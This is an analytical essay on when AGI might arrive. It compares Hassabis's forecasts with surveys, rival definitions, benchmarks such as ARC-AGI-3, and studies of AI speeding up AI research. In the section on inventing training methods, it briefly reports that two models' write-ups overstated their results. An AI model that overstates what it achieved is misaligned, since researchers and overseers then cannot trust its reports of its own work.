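Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compares the dates that AI researchers had predicted for particular milestones with what happened. AI could play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019, the year they expected. It could explain its moves in a computer game by 2022, four years early. They did not expect it to write a bestselling novel until 2046. The researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached by its predicted date, so about half the dates should prove too early and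 half too late, and a single miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

Hassabis's guesses about particular technologies have, if anything, been too cautious. In 2015 he told Bell's audience that visual work was "incredibly hard" for computers and that music suited them better. On 20VC he said that most areas were further ahead than he had expected, and gave video models as his first example. The Navier–Stokes solution also came sooner than he had guessed. But none of these advances required continual learning or long-term planning, so they are only modest evidence about AGI.

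### What researchers and forecasting sites expect

Averaging many people's forecasts removes some of the oddities of any one person's. The best-known large survey is now dated, but it shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116.

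A job consists of tasks, so these two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Many respondents evidently did not have a settled view, and their answers depended partly on how the question was worded. People who quote "what AI researchers expect" should say which question the researchers were asked.

The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey one year before, and ChatGPT was released between the two. If one year of progress could move the date that far, three more years, including agents that solve famous problems in mathematics, would very likely have moved it again. So the 2023 survey is a poor check on what Hassabis says at the end of 2026. Its definition is also somewhat more demanding than his, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper than people.

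Forecasting sites respond faster because their users can change their answers at any time. Metaculus, the most quoted site on this subject, had a median of about 2031 at the end of 2024, though that figure is also out of date now. Its main question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score highly on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming. It does not mention all the abilities of the brain. A system could therefore meet these conditions without being able to learn on the job, while one that met Hassabis's definition could fail the model-car task for lack of good robot hands.

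The Metaculus median was close to Hassabis's date, but this supports his forecast less than it would if the two were independent. Metaculus users read what laboratory leaders say and adjust their forecasts, so some of the agreement may just reflect the opinions of Hassabis and his peers.

### Financial interest and inside knowledge

Hassabis also has an interest in predicting that AGI will come soon, because Google sells AI and the promise of AGI helps any laboratory attract investors and researchers. Writing in PC Gamer, Jess Kinghorn accepted that he has expertise but took his claims "with a pinch of salt" because he stood to gain from continued investment. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (2026), the same month he spoke at Stanford of AGI around 2030.

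The timing proves very little, since he was giving interviews all year. Commercial interest also doesn't explain well how his dates have moved. Google had as much reason to promise AGI in August 2025, when he said five to 10 years, as in January 2025, when he said three to five. In 2015, DeepMind already belonged to Google and was competing for the same researchers, yet he said AGI was many decades away.

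He also has a non-financial motive, which is to get governments and economists to prepare. He told Axios that this was partly why he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative". He was referring to phrases like "foothills of the singularity", not to his dates, but someone who thinks the world is dangerously unprepared has a reason to mention the earlier end of a range, and may do so sincerely.

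Laboratory leaders see models before release and know which experiments worked, and this is the usual reply to the charge that their forecasts are self-interested. The advantage is real, but Hassabis himself has suggested that it's small. At Stanford, according to McDowell's transcript, he said that everyone can use pretty much what the frontier laboratories have "with a delay of just a few months". A lead of a few months helps a great deal in predicting next year's models, but much less in judging whether somebody will solve continual learning by 2029, because that depends on work that nobody has done yet.

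In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil, and DeepMind kept the result secret until January. Hassabis therefore already knew about the most important result in his field when he gave his lecture on 4 November, but he still put human-level AI many decades away.

Selection bias may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. Most people who start AGI laboratories thought AGI was achievable in their lifetimes, often before there was much evidence for it. Hassabis says he has worked towards it for more than 30 years. A forecaster can be sincere and still belong to a group whose members would nearly all say "soon". Agreement among laboratory leaders is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people picked at random from the field.

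Hassabis has made a version of this criticism himself. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain", and suggested that some of the messaging might be driven by ulterior motives such as raising money. In his July essay he wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen next and that even the experts disagree. That makes it more surprising that by October he was giving a one-year window.

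A rough calculation shows how much such a statement should change a listener's estimate. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, then hears a laboratory leader say "two to three years". Suppose also that the leader would say this with 80% probability if AGI were coming by then, and with 50% probability if it weren't, because selection and self-interest would often produce the same words. The statement is then 1.6 times as likely in the first case, so the listener should move from 30% to about 41%. If the second probability were 70% instead of 50%, the listener should move only to about 33%. These figures are guesses, but 50% seems closer than 70% for Hassabis, because he gave much later dates in 2015 and in August 2025, when he could easily have said "soon".

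## The case that AGI is already here: definitions and tests

Some people think AGI has already arrived, which would make Hassabis's forecast out of date. The best known is Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI. The company released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after Hassabis spoke in Seoul. Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

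His other remarks at the launch were softer. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people could reasonably call Astra the first such model. He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but now thought it had arrived piece by piece. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) presents the claim as his personal belief. Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reports that he repeated it within two weeks, telling the investment firm a16z that humanity had entered the AGI era.

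Brockman gave his opinion at a product launch that AGI had arrived, but he did not say which test Astra had passed. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That may be fair to the launch, but some people who aren't selling a model also argue that AGI has arrived.

### The argument from how we judge people

The most careful version of the argument appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist.

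They judge machines as we judge people, by what they can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing asked for. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The authors say leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that AGI does not require the third, since very few people reach it either.

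This argument is stronger than it may sound, because some common objections to AI models would also count against people. People make silly mistakes, and every human expert is ignorant of most subjects, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

The weak point is inferring all of a system's other abilities from a sample. This inference is fairly safe with people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. If someone has won a mathematics olympiad, we can assume without checking that they will remember tomorrow what we told them today. A language model may solve the same olympiad problems but fail to remember, so its test results can be weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

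*Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the *Nature* authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". One could accept that today's models have a kind of general intelligence and still deny that they are what Hassabis set out to build in 2010.

The argument from business is much looser. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth billions of dollars. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Huang explained, "You said billion, and you didn't say forever." On that reading, an AI would count as AGI if it launched one hugely popular app, even if its company went bankrupt a year later.

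### Four kinds of definition

Brockman, Chen, Huang and Hassabis disagree partly about what models can do, but mostly about what the word requires.

Some definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Fortune paraphrased this as *all* such work, a large difference because "all" includes nursing and plumbing. At the Astra launch, OpenAI used a vaguer definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

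Definitions based on breadth depend on how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, treats these two measures separately. A chess program, for example, plays very well but can do nothing else. Under this approach AGI has levels, which fits Brockman's "bits and pieces" quite well.

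Other definitions compare the system with a particular sort of person. Legg's "minimal AGI" has to do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is the human brain. A system must apply all the brain's abilities consistently, without the sudden failures on easy tasks that he calls jagged intelligence. The standard also includes the best that human brains have done, such as Einstein's work.

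A model can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another because they combine its abilities differently. Suppose a tester scores a model from 0 to 1 on each of ten abilities. Someone interested in breadth might want most of the scores to be high, while someone else might average them. Hassabis in effect uses the lowest score, so a model with nine perfect scores and one zero would average 90% but fail his test.

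### How two schemes score a model

Hendrycks and colleagues based their scheme on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The scheme divides cognition into ten areas worth 10% each. Testers give a model tasks like those in human intelligence tests and add up its scores, and a total of 100% means AGI.

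| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

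The models score zero on memory storage because they fail questions any colleague could answer, such as what the two of you discussed yesterday. Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a very long text or a search tool. The paper calls such workarounds "contortions" and does not accept them as a substitute for learning.

These are still the latest published scores. In August 2026 the scheme's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, despite several newer generations of models. Anyone can apply the tests by hand, but the total depends on the grader's judgement and on the equal weights, which the authors admit are one choice among many. They also warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all. Many university graduates would probably fall short of full marks, which require mastery of everything tested, so the scheme is stricter than "a well-educated adult"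 suggests.

People who say AGI is here may mean that models match a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this is the test built for that comparison, and that the models scored in 2025 fail it. Those who make this claim may reject the test, but they then need another way to make the comparison.

Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would run a model on many tasks for each ability, keeping the tasks secret so that the model could not have trained on them. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and work out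 where the model falls in the human range. The result would be a profile showing, for example, that a model beats 95% of people at reasoning but only 10% at learning.

DeepMind announced the framework without scores for any model, including Gemini, partly because many of the tests did not exist yet. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas where the gap was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning and planning are also on Hassabis's list of what AI still lacks, so in the spring of 2026 his own laboratory had no good way to measure some of the abilities his forecast depends on. The framework's comparison group is also easier to match than his, since a system could outscore most of a representative sample of people on all ten abilities and still be nowhere near Einstein.

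### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the test most often cited for Astra. It comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The emphasis on learning is meant to prevent a model from doing well just because it was trained on a lot of text.

The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished.

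ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. Its score rose to 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. In the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

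OpenAI advertised the higher figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that this figure is not comparable with the previous model's 7.8%, which came from a different set-up. On Astra's standard score, the rise is still eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the set-up that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing a system with human players. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up, and a system that loses a third of its score when it must rely on its own notes is not very robust.

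Other leading models soon caught up. The best score on 24 July was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By late November the ARC Prize leaderboard showed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The leaderboard's figure for GPT-6 matches that model's run with preserved reasoning, so the newer scores probably come from similar runs. Many other new models remained below 11%, including some that did well on the first version of the test. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, scored 89% on that version and 0.4% on this one.

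The results are strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which was reasonable to doubt a year earlier. They are weaker evidence that models can learn "any skill", because the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and a model doesn't need to retain anything once a game is over. Astra was also efficient only in the number of actions it took, not in cost. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, while Astra's cheapest run cost over $17,000. That run would have needed to cover more than 1,300 games to match the human price, and the benchmark has far fewer.

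ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's own proposed test of originality is to train a system only on what people knew in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at what Einstein discovered in 1905. That year Einstein explained the photoelectric effect by treating light as packets of energy, accounted for the jiggling of particles in water, and published special relativity, from which he derived the equivalence of mass and energy. Hassabis has also proposed a version in which the cut-off is 1911 and the system must arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

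The cut-off determines how much of the work is left to do. Between 1892 and 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published the equations for how lengths and times change with motion, most of them by 1900. These equations are the mathematical core of special relativity, but Lorentz still believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein dropped the ether and argued that two observers in relative motion can disagree about which events happen at the same time. A system with a cut-off of 1901 or 1904 would therefore mainly have to reinterpret existing equations, whereas one with an 1880 cut-off would also have to find them.

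Leakage is the main practical problem. Today's models have been trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, so one that derives the theory may be reproducing what it was trained on. Later knowledge can reach even models trained on old texts, through new prefaces, footnotes and books catalogued under the wrong date. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model called talkie on English texts from before 1931, and found that it still had knowledge of some later events. Modern ideas can also get in when developers use a modern model to grade an old-text model's answers.

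The experimenter can give the answer away as well. "Could two observers disagree about what is simultaneous?" already contains half of Einstein's insight. Picking the best of many answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model hits on the right principles by luck once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%,

and a physicist who knows relativity will spot it at once. In 1905 nobody could have done that. A fair test would require the system to choose its own best theory and explain why it is better than the alternatives.

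Michael Hla has tried a small version of this test. He trained a language model on texts from before 1900 and described the results of landmark experiments to it. It sometimes produced statements that resembled the new physics, for example that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but Hla thought it was too small to reason properly. We can conclude little from this either way. Far less text survives from before 1900 than modern models train on, so a model trained on it may fail because it is weak in general, and a few suggestive sentences are what the selection problem would produce. A convincing test would probably require training a model as capable as Astra on much less text.

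Hassabis's question of whether a system could invent Go is similar. AlphaGo's 37th move was original, but people had already invented the game. Part of inventing a game seems within reach. A program could generate thousands of sets of rules, train players for each, and keep the games in which players continue to improve after long practice. That would measure depth to some extent. It would not show whether people would find the game beautiful or still want to play it in 2,000 years, and a system that cannot measure those things needs something like taste.

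### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence of originality so far. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy help from AI, that the equations can break down without any such force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was also proved with AI that month.

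An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. The conjecture was that any space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere is also the same for the purposes of calculus. The model constructed counterexamples, and a proof-checking program verified the main result, as GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

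These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only recombines what it has read, because nobody had written the proofs down, and excellent mathematicians had looked for them for decades. The results are a good argument that AI has reached Chen and colleagues' highest tier, revolutionary discovery, at least in mathematics. In February, Chen and colleagues claimed only that it had reached the two lower tiers.

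The Einstein test differs from proving a conjecture. A conjecture states exactly what must be proved, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so thousands of agents can search in parallel and discard whatever fails. Einstein didn't start with a statement to prove. He had to decide that the problem lay in the idea of time, when most physicists were looking for it in the ether, and no proof-checker could have verified that he was right.

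The contrast is not absolute, because hard proofs often require new concepts, and whoever builds an exotic sphere has to imagine an object that may not exist. It also matters how much of the thinking people did. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI on their proof, and the origin of the September method is in dispute. The disproof of the Poincaré conjecture may be the better evidence of machine originality if the model chose its own approach. But people posed that problem, so it remains open whether a system can meet Hassabis's harder demand, which is to come up with new problems worth a lifetime's work.

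### Which definitions the evidence satisfies

| Definition | The best systems in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: expert ability in several fields, judged as in people | Satisfied, and exceeded in mathematics |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Satisfied for actions in small games, not shown elsewhere |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown by proofs or games, which are a tiny part of the economy |
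| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten areas | Not shown; the last published score is 57% |
| Hassabis: every ability of the brain, applied consistently | Not satisfied |

The mathematical results would not raise a Hendrycks score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which the test covers only to early university level. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant, since GPT-5 lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning for weaknesses in working out hidden rules. If the newest models have overcome those weaknesses, that alone would put them at 60%, up from GPT-5's 57%. They have surely improved in other areas too, perhaps a great deal, but without a solution to long-term memory their total cannot exceed 90%.

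Whether Astra meets the economic definition is harder to judge. In OpenAI's launch demonstrations, it formatted a contract, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return, all of which people pay for. But a demonstration shows only that a model can do a task once. An employer also needs to know how often it gets the task wrong, which Axios noted at the launch remained to be seen.

Brockman can therefore be right under a reasonable definition of AGI without contradicting Hassabis, who uses a different one. Hassabis's Seoul forecast should be judged by his own definition. He evidently did not think that Astra or the first Navier–Stokes solution met it, because in October, after both, he still put AGI two to three years away.

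## The case for an earlier date: AI that speeds up AI research

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did. In Paris in 2025, he predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model could do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He more or less stood by this when he shared a stage with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer". Hassabis still gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

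Their definitions explain little of this gap, since Amodei's standard for mental work is at least as demanding as Hassabis's. They disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up its own development.

### What divided them at Davos

Amodei expects AI laboratories to build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use each generation to build the next one faster. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. Making chips and training models would still take time, so he could imagine the process lasting a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

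People in the field call the full version of this loop recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same even faster. Hassabis accepts that a weak form, which he calls "soft self-improvement", has begun, with coding agents helping people build the next model. He doubts that every field will be able to close the loop without people. A computer can quickly check code and mathematics, but a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. He also thinks that coming up with a new question or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that "one or two missing ingredients" may still be needed.

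He added that closing the loop in messier fields might require AGI itself. If so, the loop can't produce AGI on its own. He also counts working robots as part of AGI, and physical machines would slow the loop down. If self-improvement doesn't work, he said, laboratories will need other advances, such as continual learning and world models (internal models of how an environment behaves).

Amodei thought that he and Hassabis ultimately disagreed about how soon AI could do the coding needed to build better AI. But they also differed on whether faster coding would be enough. Hassabis was less sure of that, though he agreed that the loop could work for coding.

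### How the loop works, with numbers

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, code it, test it on smaller models and interpret the results. The changes that work go into the next large training run. If AI takes over the coding, researchers can test more ideas each month, and the next model should arrive sooner. That model will probably also be better at coding, so it can do more of the work on its successor.

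Suppose that each new generation of models takes 12 months of work, half of it coding and running experiments, and that AI does this half ten times faster. Those six months shrink to 0.6, so the generation takes 6.6 months. Even if AI did its half instantly, the generation would still take six months. If AI could do three quarters of the work ten times faster, the generation would take 3.9 months, and if it could do only one quarter, 9.3. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

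Progress in later generations depends on how researchers spend the other six months. A better coder makes no difference if they are waiting for chips to finish experiments, but a better model may take over some of the work if they are deciding what to try and what the results mean. The last column of the table shows the result if, in each generation from the second on, AI takes over half of the remaining human judgement and does it ten times faster.

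| Generation | Months needed if compute limits the rest | Months needed if human judgement limits the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First with AI help | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Second | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Third | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 6.6 | 1.9 |

Four generations would take 48 months without AI's help. With it, they would take about 26 months if compute is the limit and about 15 if judgement is the limit. Amodei expects progress to keep accelerating, which happens only in the last case.

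The table doesn't account for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each generation needed 50% more work than the one before, the last column would become 6.6, 5.9, 5.7 and 6.3 months. AI would be doing more than 90% of the work by the fourth generation, but new models would arrive at about the same rate as in the first. For a closed loop to produce an explosion, the gains from each generation must therefore outpace the growing difficulty of the next.

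### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review became a bottleneck because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, much as Amdahl's law would predict.

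OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day they worked themselves. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents produced. By the summer, models were writing most of the code but were not doing an engineer's whole job unaided. Amodei's window of six to 12 months ends in January 2027.

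These figures measure activity, which is only loosely related to progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure progress directly with a team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

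The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the finding on trust, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate.

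A better training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, can also speed up progress, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. But reasoning models were already common well before October 2025, when METR's period of faster progress begins, so they probably explain only part of that speed-up.

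If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her reasoning has two steps. Models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms, and AI research assistants mainly speed up the second. If the two contributed equally before, doubling the total would require algorithms to improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

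√(labour × compute),

and tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* has a lower guess, that researchers working about five times faster would double overall progress.

Anthropic's staff estimate that the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Cotra notes that this fits her figure surprisingly well, but the estimate is weak support for it. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

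Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this acceleration gives superintelligence, AI far better than any person, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement could come in 2027, and reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Both possibilities depend on the speed-up compounding, as in the last column of the table. If research speed doubled once and then levelled off, the effect would be smaller but still large, since five years of research at the old pace would take two and a half. That matches the two to three years Hassabis gave in October, though he may have reached his estimate another way.

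### Choosing which experiments to run

If compute is the limit, a laboratory can still speed up by choosing better experiments, so that it needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models do this. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting the best training text from a large, messy collection, and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

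The human competition was strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading laboratories and universities, gave them the same coding agent and budget, and used only the best human attempt at each task. They measured compute efficiency, so a model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about $280 a run compared with about $9,100 for an expert. In the compute column of the table, that efficiency would cut the six months of experiments to 2.6 months and the whole generation to 3.2 months. The trend may matter more than the score, because the best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

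Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, with assumptions chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models will get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at choosing experiments.

Two of their other results are less favourable to an early date. Models have been reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final solutions, ignoring compute, has not improved any faster. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

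They also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. None of the human experts invented anything either. The tasks rewarded skilled use of existing methods, so the test gives almost no evidence of whether models can come up with the sort of idea that Hassabis thinks may be missing.

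### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Fable's score may understate the abilities of Anthropic's in-house AI, because the company deliberately limited Fable's abilities in frontier AI research. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had knowledge of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

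*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

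The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and gave up their most ambitious goals within about ten hours. An AI reviewer kept rejecting their drafts, often for the same faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats rather than starting over, although both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

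The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the grades were so low that bias alone is unlikely to explain them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

Hassabis's doubt is about the step before this one, choosing the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers borderline or better for a workshop but rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions, so the low ratings are only weak support for Hassabis's doubt.

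Anthropic's evidence suggests that AI models can often catch a researcher's mistakes but don't yet match good researchers' best judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

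### Why the results point different ways

Opus 4.8, the model whose papers Kirgis's graders rejected, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, nearly level with the best human experts. The same model produced both results, so model quality cannot be the main reason the TasteVal result looks so much better.

A more likely reason is that TasteVal gives a model a reliable score after each experiment, so the model can tell whether it is making progress. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of their tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with this explanation.

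The lack of a score also makes judgement hard to train. Anthropic built a test of research taste from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers agreed with its answers only about 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Developers can reward a model thousands of times a day for writing a faster program, but it is less clear what to reward when experts disagree this often about which project is better.

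Newer models have not obviously solved this. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own staff's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, as Kirgis's agents had.

How much this delays AGI depends on how much of AI research needs such judgement. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, METR's doubling is unsurprising, and models could speed up research a great deal without having an idea as important as the transformer. But AGI may need another such idea, and Hassabis puts the odds that it does at about even.

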